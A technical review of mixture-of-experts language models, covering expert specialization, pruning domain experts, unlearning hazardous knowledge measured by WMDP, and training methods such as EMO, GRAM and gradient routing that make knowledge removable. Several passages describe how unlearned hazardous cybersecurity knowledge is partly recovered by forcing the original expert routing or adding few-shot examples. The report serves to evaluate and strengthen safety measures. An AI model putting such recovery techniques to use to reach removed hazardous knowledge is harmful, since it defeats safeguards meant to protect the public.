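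Their other results give more reason for doubt. The original gpt-oss-20b scored 76.4% on biology. Boosting its top 20 biology experts fivefold raised this to 78.7%, but boosting only the top 5 or top 10 lowered it to 73.6% and 73.3%. When they multiplied the weights of the same 20 experts by 0.1 instead of 5, the model scored 77.0%. If those experts had been essential for biology, reducing their influence should have lowered the score. This result is only suggestive, because the method can also apply the factor to raw routing scores, and multiplying a negative score by 0.1 raises it.

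The largest gain was on the biology questions of GPQA Diamond, where gpt-oss-20b went from 47.4% to 84.2%, or from 9 to 16 correct answers out of 19. In the only removal test, with one mathematics expert boosted, the researchers switched off a low-scoring expert in the same layer, and the model answered 54 out of 100 questions correctly instead of 56.

### Deleting one domain's experts

*Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, by Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), reports a much more direct test on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 routed experts per layer. The researchers ranked the experts in each layer by their total routing weight, separately for mathematics, science and programming problems. For each domain, they then removed the experts in its top 128 that were not in the top 128 for either of the other two. Unlike DeepSeekMoE's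 masking test, this one removes the same experts for every token.

| Experts removed | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Programming | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Each removal lowered the model's score in the matching domain by 8 to 12 percentage points, while the other scores fell by at most 2.3 points and sometimes rose. This is good evidence of functional specialization, because general damage would have lowered all three scores and so can't easily explain the pattern. The result also shows that routing weights can help locate this specialization.

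The comparison lacks a random control. Removing another domain's experts partly serves as one, but imperfectly, because the researchers chose experts that the other domains use relatively little, which almost guarantees that scores in those domains fall less. A stricter control would remove experts that receive as much routing weight on mathematics but also serve other domains. If that lowered the mathematics score as much, the drop would show only that the model needs the experts it uses, not that the exclusive ones hold anything special.

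Disabling the experts for a subject also leaves most of the model's ability in that subject intact. Without its mathematics experts, the model still solved 87% as many competition problems as before. Without its science experts, it kept about 74% of its advantage over guessing on GPQA, where guessing would score 25% because each question has four options. These benchmarks mostly test reasoning, so disabling experts might affect knowledge of a narrow body of facts differently.

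### Keeping only one domain's experts

Most work on expert pruning has the opposite aim, which is to make a smaller model that still does one job well. Developers keep the experts that matter for that job and remove the rest. Dong and colleagues scored experts using 25 sample problems from a domain and the model's own answers. An expert's score for a token is its routing weight times the length of its output vector. They then added up each expert's scores across tokens, giving more weight to tokens whose hidden states the routed experts changed most.

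DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.2% on AIME 2024 with only the best 128 experts kept in each layer, slightly more than the full model. With a random half, it scored 8.3%. Keeping the experts that the router selected most often gave 19.3%, while keeping those with the highest total routing weight gave 70.1%. How often the router selects an expert is evidently a poor guide to how much that expert contributes to the model's performance.

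The experiment shows that the kept experts are sufficient for mathematics, but not that they store only mathematics or that the discarded experts store none. If both halves store the same theorem, for example, the model can lose either half and still use it.

Dong and colleagues provide direct evidence that domains share experts. They also selected a single half of the experts to serve several domains at once, including mathematics, programming, science, medicine and finance. The resulting model averaged 61.5% across eight tests, against 67.2% for the full model. It scored 75.9% on AIME 2024 and 91.2% on medical licensing questions, close to the full model's 77.1% and 92.7%, so the experts needed for mathematics and medicine fit in the same half of the model. The finance score fell much further, from 82.1% to 58.0%.

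REAP, a pruning method by Lasby and colleagues, scores each expert by multiplying its routing weight by the norm of its output and averaging the result over the tokens routed to it. It then deletes the experts with the lowest scores. Because the score is an average rather than a total, a rarely selected expert can survive if its output is large when it runs. When Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2, accuracy at writing code fell by no more than 2%.

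Good performance on code does not show how much of a pruned model's other knowledge survived. Zhou and colleagues tested two published models that had been pruned with REAP. GLM-4.7-Flash had lost a quarter of its experts and kept 86% of its original performance on question answering. Qwen3-30B-A3B had lost half and kept 67%. Both kept more of their performance on generation tasks such as writing code. Pruning had selectively removed some knowledge, but neither model had unlearned much.

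The abilities a pruned model loses also depend heavily on the text used to choose which neurons to keep. When Zhou and colleagues kept half of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using text from eleven domains to choose them, the model scored 0.6% on the coding test HumanEval. Choosing the same number of neurons with only the five domains of free-form text raised the score to 63.4%, so the first result doesn't show that a model of this size is too small to program.

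### Unlearning, WMDP and RMU

Deleting experts is one possible form of unlearning, but most methods keep the model's structure and train it further. They use a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set of other text. The training minimizes

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

where the first term rewards failure on the forget set, the second penalizes changes on the retain set, and λ sets the balance. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the forget set becomes harder to predict. The ideal result would be a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set, but checking this exactly would mean retraining from scratch.

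Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced a widely used test and a method in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). WMDP consists of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Researchers usually report it alongside MMLU, hoping that WMDP accuracy will fall to 25% and MMLU accuracy will stay unchanged. A WMDP score of 25% could mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but can't use it.

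Their method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It picks a layer and a random vector v, and trains the model to minimize

L = ‖h(x_f) − c · v‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x_f) is the hidden state at that layer for text from the forget set, and c is a large constant. The first term pushes this hidden state towards a meaningless target, so later layers receive little useful information. In the second term, h(x_r) and h₀(x_r) are the hidden states for retain text in the new and original models, and α controls how strongly training keeps them close to each other.

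In a mixture-of-experts model, training can reach this formula's target by altering the router so that hazardous text goes to different experts, without changing the weights that hold the knowledge.

### Unlearning a single expert

*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied standard unlearning methods to Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The methods harmed these models' other abilities much more than they did in two dense models. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the intended target, from 41.9% to 29.5%, but also lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 59.8% to 33.9%.

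In the original DeepSeek-V2-Lite, six to nine of the 64 experts in a layer processed most of the tokens from the forget set. As unlearning went on, the router selected fewer of these experts for that text. Freezing the routers did not stop the shift, because changes to the experts in one layer alter the hidden states that reach the next router. Zhuang and colleagues infer that unlearning leaves the relevant experts intact and damages others that never held the knowledge. The shift is well supported, but only routing weights support the claim about which experts held the knowledge.

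The proposed remedy, SEUF, finds the expert with the highest average routing weight on the forget set and trains only that expert and its router. An extra loss trains the router to keep selecting that expert. The table shows results with RMU. Standard RMU trains all the experts in three layers, and the last row applies RMU to a randomly chosen expert.

| Version of RMU | Qwen, WMDP-Cyber | Qwen, MMLU | DeepSeek, WMDP-Cyber | DeepSeek, MMLU |
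|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| Standard | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| One chosen expert | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| One random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

Training one expert, or 0.06% of the parameters, brought accuracy on the material to be forgotten close to guessing and preserved most of the MMLU score. Comparisons with a randomly selected expert were mixed. In Qwen, training the chosen expert worked far better than training the random one. In DeepSeek, training the random expert produced slightly more forgetting but lowered the MMLU score by 2.4 points more. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may not mean much.

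A second benchmark measured how well models forgot facts about 100 celebrities. In both models, targeting the chosen expert removed more of the measured knowledge, but targeting a random one still removed at least half. DeepSeek's score fell from 0.54 to 0.01 with the chosen expert and to 0.12 with a random one.

These results could occur even if the chosen expert never held the hazardous knowledge. RMU trains the expert to add a misleading vector whenever hazardous text passes through it, which could stop later layers from using knowledge stored anywhere in the model. The size of the target vectors fits this explanation, since Zhuang and colleagues set the scaling coefficient c to 8,000 for Qwen and 32,000 for DeepSeek. They didn't test whether deleting the altered expert brings the knowledge back, a result that would show the expert had been blocking it.

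Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. To make DeepSeek forget the celebrity facts, they changed the top expert from different layers and compared the resulting models at about the same level of forgetting. Changing the highest-ranked expert, which had an average routing weight of 0.211, left MMLU at 54.9%, while changing an expert with less than half that weight, 0.094, left it at 54.4%. If the facts had been in one expert, changing a different expert in a different layer should not have worked equally well. MMLU dropped sharply only at lower weights, falling to 23.6% for an expert with a weight of 0.062.

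Zhuang and colleagues also attacked one unlearned model with 400 prompts optimized to make it answer, and recovered none of the unlearned knowledge. They did not test whether further training would restore it.

### Knowledge that survives behind the router

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, tested more directly whether unlearning hides knowledge by redirecting the router. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they measured routing stability, the Jaccard similarity between the experts selected on the retain set before and after unlearning. Standard RMU reduced it from 1 to 0.43, so only about five of a token's eight experts stayed the same.

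GRIP is a constraint designed to prevent this, and it can be added to any unlearning method. It limits how training may change each expert's row in the router. For retain text originally routed to the expert, the expert's score must stay the same. For other retain text, the score may change, but not enough to displace a selected expert. Because training can then do little unlearning through the router, it has to change the experts themselves, and it may change all of them. The constraint makes training take 1.71 times as long.

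To look for hidden knowledge, Zhu and colleagues took WMDP cybersecurity questions on which the model's expert selection had shifted. They reran the unlearned model on these questions, but forced it to use the experts the original router would have selected.

| Version of RMU | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Routing stability | WMDP-Cyber, original selection forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26 | 35 | 0.43 | 37 |
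| With SEUF | 25 | 58 | 0.89 | 33 |
| With GRIP | 24 | 65 | 0.96 | 27 |

Restoring the original expert selection raised accuracy by 11 percentage points after standard RMU, by 8 after SEUF and by 3 after GRIP. The rise after standard RMU is good evidence that the model still had some of the knowledge that RMU appeared to remove. The researchers conclude that this knowledge was still in the bypassed experts. That is plausible, but restoring the original selection also restores the hidden states that later layers were trained to process, so some of the knowledge may have been in attention or elsewhere. Forcing the model to use other experts would be a useful control.

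Freezing the router did not work as well as GRIP. Routing stability still fell to 0.57 because the hidden states changed, and MMLU accuracy fell to 32%.

Zhu and colleagues also varied how many experts unlearning could change. With GRIP's constraint in place, forcing the original selection raised accuracy by 7 points when unlearning could change only the top expert, and by 3 points when it could change all of them. This suggests that the knowledge is spread over several experts, as one would expect from ordinary training. But the gap is only 4 points, and the paper describes a rise of 3 points as within noise.

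An attacker can recover some of the knowledge without controlling the router. Putting five example questions in the prompt raised accuracy to 38% after standard RMU, about as much as forcing the original experts did. With SEUF it rose to 33%, and with GRIP to 28%, close to the 27% of an unlearned dense model. All of these attacks leave the weights unchanged, so briefly training the unlearned model on cybersecurity text would be a stricter test of whether GRIP had erased the knowledge or only made it harder to reach.

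## Training experts to form groups by domain

Ordinary training does little to make experts specialize by subject. Developers can train for this specialization by adding a loss that rewards differences between experts or by restricting which experts may process which text. Some of these methods need a domain label for every document. Only a few of their inventors have tested how removing a domain's experts harms the model.

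### Losses that push experts apart

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, fine-tune finished models with two new losses alongside the usual load-balancing loss. Their orthogonality loss compares the outputs of the experts that process the same token:

L_orth = Σₜ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖ [ (oₜᵢ · oₜⱼ) / (oₜⱼ · oₜⱼ + ε) ] oₜⱼ ‖²

Here oₜᵢ is the output of selected expert i for token t, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vector inside the double bars is the part of one expert's output that lies along another's. In the toy layer from the beginning of this report, experts 1 and 3 output (1, 0) and (−1, 2). The part of (−1, 2) along (1, 0) is (−1, 0), with a squared length of 1. The part of (1, 0) along (−1, 2) is (0.2, −0.4), with a squared length of 0.2. The loss for this token is therefore 1.2. If expert 3 had output (0, 2), at a right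 angle to expert 1's output, the loss would be zero.

The variance loss rewards decisive routing:

L_var = −(1/N) Σₜ Σᵢ (sₜᵢ − s̄ᵢ)²

In this formula, sₜᵢ is token t's routing weight for expert i, and s̄ᵢ is the average of that weight over the batch. Suppose a batch has two tokens, whose weights for two experts are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The loss is −0.02. If the weights change to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the loss falls to −0.32, but each expert's average weight is still 0.5.

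The variance loss can therefore coexist with balancing, which constrains only the averages. The orthogonality loss can too, because it trains the experts' own weights, which get no gradient from their layer's load-balancing loss. Guo and colleagues prove that loads can be even while routing weights vary. This doesn't guarantee that training will achieve both, but their measurements suggest it does. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a measure of load imbalance settled at 2.48 with the balancing loss, whether or not they added the new losses, and at 6.14 without any of these losses.

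The new losses reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45% and raised the variance of routing weights by more than 150%. Compared with fine-tuning that used only the balancing loss, they also raised average accuracy over 11 tests from 24.8% to 32.9% in DeepSeekMoE, from 34.5% to 39.5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 44.3% to 48.7% in Moonlight.

These gains are weak evidence of specialization by domain, because neither loss depends on what the text is about. Two experts could produce orthogonal outputs and still both process text on every subject. A hash layer, which gives each token's full weight to one arbitrary expert, would have a very low variance loss.

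The researchers also fine-tuned each model separately for each test, on 6,000 examples chosen to suit it. On text that narrow, balancing spreads a single subject over all the experts, no matter how many sequences the loss is computed over. Training with no extra losses gave better results than training with only the balancing loss. Part of the improvement may therefore come from offsetting the balancing loss, which suits varied pre-training text better than narrow fine-tuning text.

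### Pushing domains apart

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, use domain labels directly. They average the router's probabilities over all the text from each domain in a batch, then reward the model for making those averages differ. For two domains with average probabilities P and Q,

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), where M = (P + Q)/2

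This quantity, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when P and Q are identical and log 2 (about 0.69) when they have no expert in common. The expert-divergence loss is the average of −log(JS(P, Q) + ε) over all pairs of domains in the batch.

The earlier layer has four experts and receives equal amounts of code and prose. If both domains give every expert a probability of ¼, the divergence is 0 and the loss is about 18, with ε set to 10⁻⁸. If the probabilities are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) for code and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) for prose, the divergence is 0.19 and the loss is 1.65. If code uses only experts 1 and 2 and prose uses only experts 3 and 4, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.37. The overall load is perfectly even in all three cases.

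Li, Chen and colleagues express this as an identity. They measure the total diversity of routing by how far individual tokens' probabilities differ from the overall average, and show that it is the sum of diversity between domains and diversity within them:

[H(all) − H(token)] = [H(all) − H(domain)] + [H(domain) − H(token)]

H(all) is the entropy of the routing probabilities averaged over all tokens, H(domain) is the mean entropy of the domain averages, and H(token) is the mean entropy of single tokens' probabilities. Suppose the router in the example always chooses one expert with certainty and the loads are even. Then H(token) is 0 and H(all) is log 4, or about 1.39. If each domain uses all four experts equally, all of this entropy comes from variation within domains. If each domain uses its own two experts equally, half of it comes from differences between domains. Balancing allows either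 split, and the new loss shifts the entropy towards differences between domains. This works only if the balancing loss also counts tokens from several domains together, since a batch of only code would use two of the four experts and count as unbalanced.

The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 40% were English, 40% Chinese and 20% mathematics. They tried using these three categories as domain labels, and also tried a finer set of 49 labels that split the English and Chinese text into 24 topics each. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

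| Total parameters | Standard model | 3 labels | 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8 billion | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
| 15 billion | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

The finer labels improved results at every model size, but only slightly. About half of the largest model's improvement came from one test, the harder set of ARC science questions. The extra loss term slowed that model's training by about 2%.

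To test functional specialization, they shuffled the rows of the router in one layer at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. In most layers, this raised perplexity more in the models trained with the new loss, which means their experts were harder to interchange. The rise was by far the largest in one early layer of the model trained with 49 labels. However, shuffling would also damage a hash layer, so the test can't show that the experts specialized by subject. It also didn't compare topics, because the three validation sets were English, Chinese and mathematics.

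### Giving each domain its own expert

A stricter approach replaces the learned choice of expert with the domain label. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) introduced DEMix, a model in which each layer has one expert for each of eight sources of text, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. During training, every token in a document goes to the expert for that document's source. The model needs no load balancing, because the researchers supply equal amounts of text from each source.

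Removing a domain is then simple. Gururangan and colleagues compared the resulting model with one retrained without that domain, which is the right reference. The table gives perplexity on each domain for their smallest model.

| Domain | Expert active | Expert removed | Never trained on the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
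| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing a domain's expert raised perplexity 83% as much as never training on that domain, but only 65% as much for medical papers. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removal does not guarantee complete forgetting, because text from every domain also trains the shared attention and token embeddings. For news articles, removal left the model worse than one never trained on them, which suggests that high perplexity can partly reflect disruption to the model instead of lost knowledge.

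With this fixed division, the largest model matched a dense model's average perplexity of 13.8 but did worse on Reddit comments (30.6 against 28.4), news and general web text. These sources overlap with others, and an expert trained on only one of them can't learn from the rest. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that discrete domains are "too rigid". They lowered average perplexity to 13.4 by weighting each expert's predictions by how probable its domain was, given the text so far. For Reddit comments, the weights were about 80% for the Reddit expert, 11% for web text and 8% for news.

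Real domains also rarely have equal amounts of data. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that DEMix performs poorly when some domains are much smaller than others, because each expert has to learn basic language from its own text.

Starting from a trained model avoids that problem. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) made three copies of Llama-2 7B and trained them separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The copies improved in their own domains but got worse at other tasks. The mathematics copy rose from 14.7% to 39.5% on GSM8K but fell from 58.5% to 37.1% on TriviaQA. The copies' feed-forward networks then became experts in a single model, together with those of the original. The attention weights were averaged, and the whole model was trained on all the data with a load-balancing loss.

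This last stage makes the parts work together but weakens the link between each expert and its data. Mathematical text may now train the code expert, and it also trains the shared attention layers. Deleting the mathematics expert would therefore leave some of the influence of mathematical text in the model.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids joint training on the separate datasets so that organizations can contribute to a shared model without sharing their data. Each organization receives a public model with 7 billion parameters and adds one expert. It trains that expert and its router row on private data, while the attention and a copy of the public expert stay frozen. Training alongside the same public expert makes the new experts compatible with it and, indirectly, with one another. Merging them consists mostly of stacking their router rows into one matrix.

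Only an organization's own expert and router row are trained on its data, so deleting them removes that dataset's influence on the weights. This is a much stronger guarantee than DEMix offers, but it doesn't extend to the facts in the dataset, because the public data may contain them too. When Shi and colleagues removed a news expert, the model's score for writing news fell and its other scores hardly changed. But the full model had scored only 4.7 points higher than the public model on that test (80.7 against 76.0), so there was little to lose. Removing the mathematics expert would be a more informative test, since the public model scored 8.2 in mathematics and the full model 48.5.

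A four-expert version of FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across its benchmarks, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data scored 51.5 with twice the computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3. FlexOlmo's experts are large, and the eight-expert version uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters for each token, so it has little of the sparsity that reduces computation in other mixture-of-experts models.

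All three methods require someone to choose the domains and label the data in advance. Wang, Bhagia and Min object that labels are expensive and often ambiguous, and that a new kind of task may have no obvious expert. This objection is serious for a general-purpose model but matters less to a developer who already knows which subject must be removable.

### How EMO chooses a pool of experts

EMO replaces labels with document boundaries. Most documents are about one thing, so Wang, Bhagia and Min require all the tokens in a document to choose their experts from a common pool, which the router itself selects. In each layer, the pool contains the d experts with the highest average probability over the document's T tokens:

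Pool = the d experts with the highest values of (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(i)

The layer then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ∈Pool pₜ(j) if expert i is in the pool, and 0 otherwise

Each token goes to the k experts with the highest rescaled probabilities. The layer also has a shared expert.

Suppose a layer has six routed experts, with k = 2 and d = 3, and a document consists of four tokens.

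| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| enzyme | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| binds | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| glucose | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

In a standard model, "The" would go to experts 4 and 6, which perhaps process articles in every kind of text, and the other tokens would use experts 1, 2 and 3. In EMO, the pool is experts 1, 2 and 3, so the router has to choose among them for "The" as well. Its probabilities for these experts add up to 0.20, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. "The" goes to experts 2 and 3, which now learn to process it in texts about enzymes. Each group of experts has to learn some ordinary grammar like this, which makes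 the group usable on its own but repeats learning that a standard model can do once.

The pool depends on the whole document, so it leaks information about tokens that the model has yet to predict. Expert-choice routing has the same problem, but the leak should be much smaller here because the router selects one pool per document in each layer instead of making a separate choice for every token.

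For each document, the training code draws the pool size d uniformly at random from all values between k and the number of routed experts. In test versions trained on only 130 billion tokens, random sizes gave higher accuracy on MMLU than a fixed size. With d fixed at 32, accuracy was 36.6% with 32 experts available and 33.6% with all 128. With random sizes, it was 37.0% and 38.1%. The same experiments give little support to the paper's claim that a shared expert helps. With d fixed and no fine-tuning, adding a shared expert improved accuracy for the full model but lowered it slightly at the four smaller sizes tested.

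EMO also needs global-batch balancing, because balancing over a narrow scope would penalize the use of a limited pool of experts. Global balancing also made training more stable, with fewer sudden jumps in the gradient.

### What EMO can do with fewer experts

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and each token uses eight. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens. For comparison, they trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data. The two models scored similarly with all experts available.

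| Benchmark | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five generative tests | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The paper describes EMO as matching the standard model, which is slightly generous. EMO is behind on four of the five rows, most clearly on the generative tests and GSM8K. It is also behind on every row when the models are trained on 130 billion tokens, so the small gap is probably real.

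The more important test used only some of the experts. For each of 16 subject groups in MMLU and 13 in MMLU-Pro, and for GSM8K, the researchers ranked the experts by their average routing probability on sample questions and discarded the lowest-ranked. EMO lost about 1 percentage point with 25% of the experts and about 3 with 12.5%, while the standard model lost about 10 and 15. On MMLU, a 15-point loss from a score of 42.4% would leave a model only about 2 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

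The next table gives EMO's scores without further fine-tuning. It also includes a standard model trained with the pool rule only in a final stage of 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept | EMO, MMLU | Pool rule added late, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
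| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

When the rule was added late in training, keeping only 16 experts lowered the MMLU score by 6.9 points, compared with 2.9 points for EMO. A developer could therefore give an existing model some of this domain structure, but less than by training it with the rule from the start.

The result does not depend on an elaborate method for choosing experts. A single sample question, with worked examples in its prompt, was enough to find a good subset. EMO performed about as well when experts were ranked by routing probability as when they were chosen by the more elaborate method that Dong and colleagues used on DeepSeek-R1. The elaborate method helped the standard model when many experts remained, but that model still deteriorated sharply with smaller subsets. Random subsets of either model soon fell to the level of guessing as they got smaller.

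MMLU and MMLU-Pro each have a category called "other", which collects miscellaneous subjects. In this category, EMO's subsets of 32 and 8 experts did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, although they matched or beat such models on the remaining subjects. Wang, Bhagia and Min leave the category out of their averages because it is not a specific domain. They also take the poor results there as evidence that the groups are specialized, since a small group should struggle with a mixture of subjects.

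Routing patterns support this. When the researchers grouped tokens by their routing, EMO's clusters corresponded to themes such as health, US politics, news reporting, and film and music. Some of these, such as news reporting, are kinds of writing more than subjects. The clustering follows partly from the training rule, which pushes the tokens of one document towards the same experts. But the rule does not require two separate articles about health to use the same pool of experts, so the themes are still informative. In a larger comparison of 20 million web documents in 24 labelled domains, average expert use differed much more between domains in EMO than in the standard model, especially in later layers.

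### Keeping a domain's experts and removing them

Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that a future use could be to disable one domain's experts and keep the rest, for example to exclude gambling or adult content from an application for children, or to limit access to biomedical knowledge that could be misused. They did not report a test of this.

Their experiments can't replace that test because they show that the kept experts are sufficient for a subject, not that they are necessary. The same is true of the pruned versions of DeepSeek-R1. The 96 experts discarded for health might also be able to answer health questions, in which case deleting the other 32 would achieve little. The model might also use many of those 32 for biology questions, so deleting them could make it worse at biology.

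Selecting experts by how often the router uses them may also work less well for removal. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers disabled six groups of experts in a large standard model and compared each with random groups of the same size. Only the Arabic group was clearly separable. A group's share of the routing did not predict how important the group was or how selective the damage from disabling it would be.

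EMO's random pool size is another reason to doubt that deleting a domain's experts would remove its knowledge. A document about virology receives a pool larger than 32 experts 79% of the time, and the average pool contains about 67 of the 127 routed experts. The router still selects its highest-ranked experts most often, but many others can also be trained on the same text. Varying the pool size lets EMO work with subsets of any size, but it may also spread some knowledge of virology well beyond the experts a developer would delete. Applying the four tests of removal to the released model would show how much of that knowledge remains after deletion.

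## Moving target knowledge into experts that can be removed

In EMO, the router chooses the experts for each document, so many experts can learn from the same subject. A developer who knows in advance which subject must be removable can instead set aside some weights for it and control which text can change them. Researchers first did this during pretraining, before the model had learned the subject. REX, published in October 2026, does it with finished mixture-of-experts models, which already hold the knowledge in many places.

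### Gradient routing

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes a prediction, and a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change to improve that prediction. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed leaving the forward pass unchanged and masking parts of the backward pass differently for each kind of text. A mask value of 1 lets the training signal through, and 0 blocks it. If the signal from virology text reaches only one block of weights, the developer can later delete that block and the knowledge stored in it.

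Leaving the virology text out of training, called data filtering, would be simpler, but gradient routing has an advantage when some of that text is unlabelled. Suppose the model's score for the correct next word in a virology text is c + m, where c comes from the general weights and m from the removable ones, and training pushes the score towards 1. Labelled texts can change only m, which rises to 1. An unlabelled virology text can change both, but the prediction is already right, so c stays near 0. With filtering there is no m, so the unlabelled text pushes c towards 1.

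Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In one experiment, they restricted the training signal from the word "California" to a single entry of the hidden state. That entry also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the restriction had never applied to those words. In a model of children's stories, gradient routing removed a target topic better than filtering whenever some of the target stories were unlabelled, but it made the model worse at other stories. DEMix, which gives each domain its own expert, failed in the same test because its target expert was trained only on the labelled target stories, while the other expert was trained on the rest, including the unlabelled target stories.

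They also tested the method on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was general. After a brief repair on web text and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The method therefore achieved some selective removal, though much less than the initial increases in loss might suggest.

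### Removable weights during pretraining

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Text labelled as the target can change only the removable weights. For some of the other text, the training code sets the removable weights to zero in the forward pass, so the model learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole model as usual.

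A test of how much unlabelled text leaks into the general weights used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

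A more realistic test used SGTM to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers converted each loss into the amount of training computation an ordinary model would need to reach it. On general knowledge, using SGTM was equivalent to giving up about 5% of the training computation. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the figure was 38%, compared with 7% for filtering out only the biology articles and 67% for filtering out articles on those related subjects too. SGTM removed biology more thoroughly than the narrower filter but did more harm to the model's knowledge of related subjects.

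SGTM's removal was hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on biology text until they predicted it as well as the original model. This took 92 million tokens after SGTM, the same as after strict filtering, but only 13 million after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles hidden states. All of these results concern prediction loss, because the models were too small to answer questions about hazardous biology meaningfully.

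Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several removable subjects with GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large feed-forward network that is always active and a small module for each subject. GRAM has no learned router, so it isn't a mixture of experts in the usual sense. During training, the label on the text determines which module is active, and afterwards the developer chooses which modules to keep. The general weights can also learn from target text, and did so half the time in the main experiments. When they learn from it more often, performance on the subject improves but removal is less complete.

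A single GRAM training run with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp produces 16 combinations, while filtering needs a separate run for each. Roland and colleagues compared five of the combinations and found that GRAM came close to the filtered models with a fifth of the training compute. Their score is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss, so 1 means no ability was lost. When they removed half of the labels, the score on subjects that should have been forgotten was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

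That is good evidence for absorption when labels are missing at random. But a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, which may also be less likely to activate the right module. Roland and colleagues leave open whether absorption would still occur in that case.

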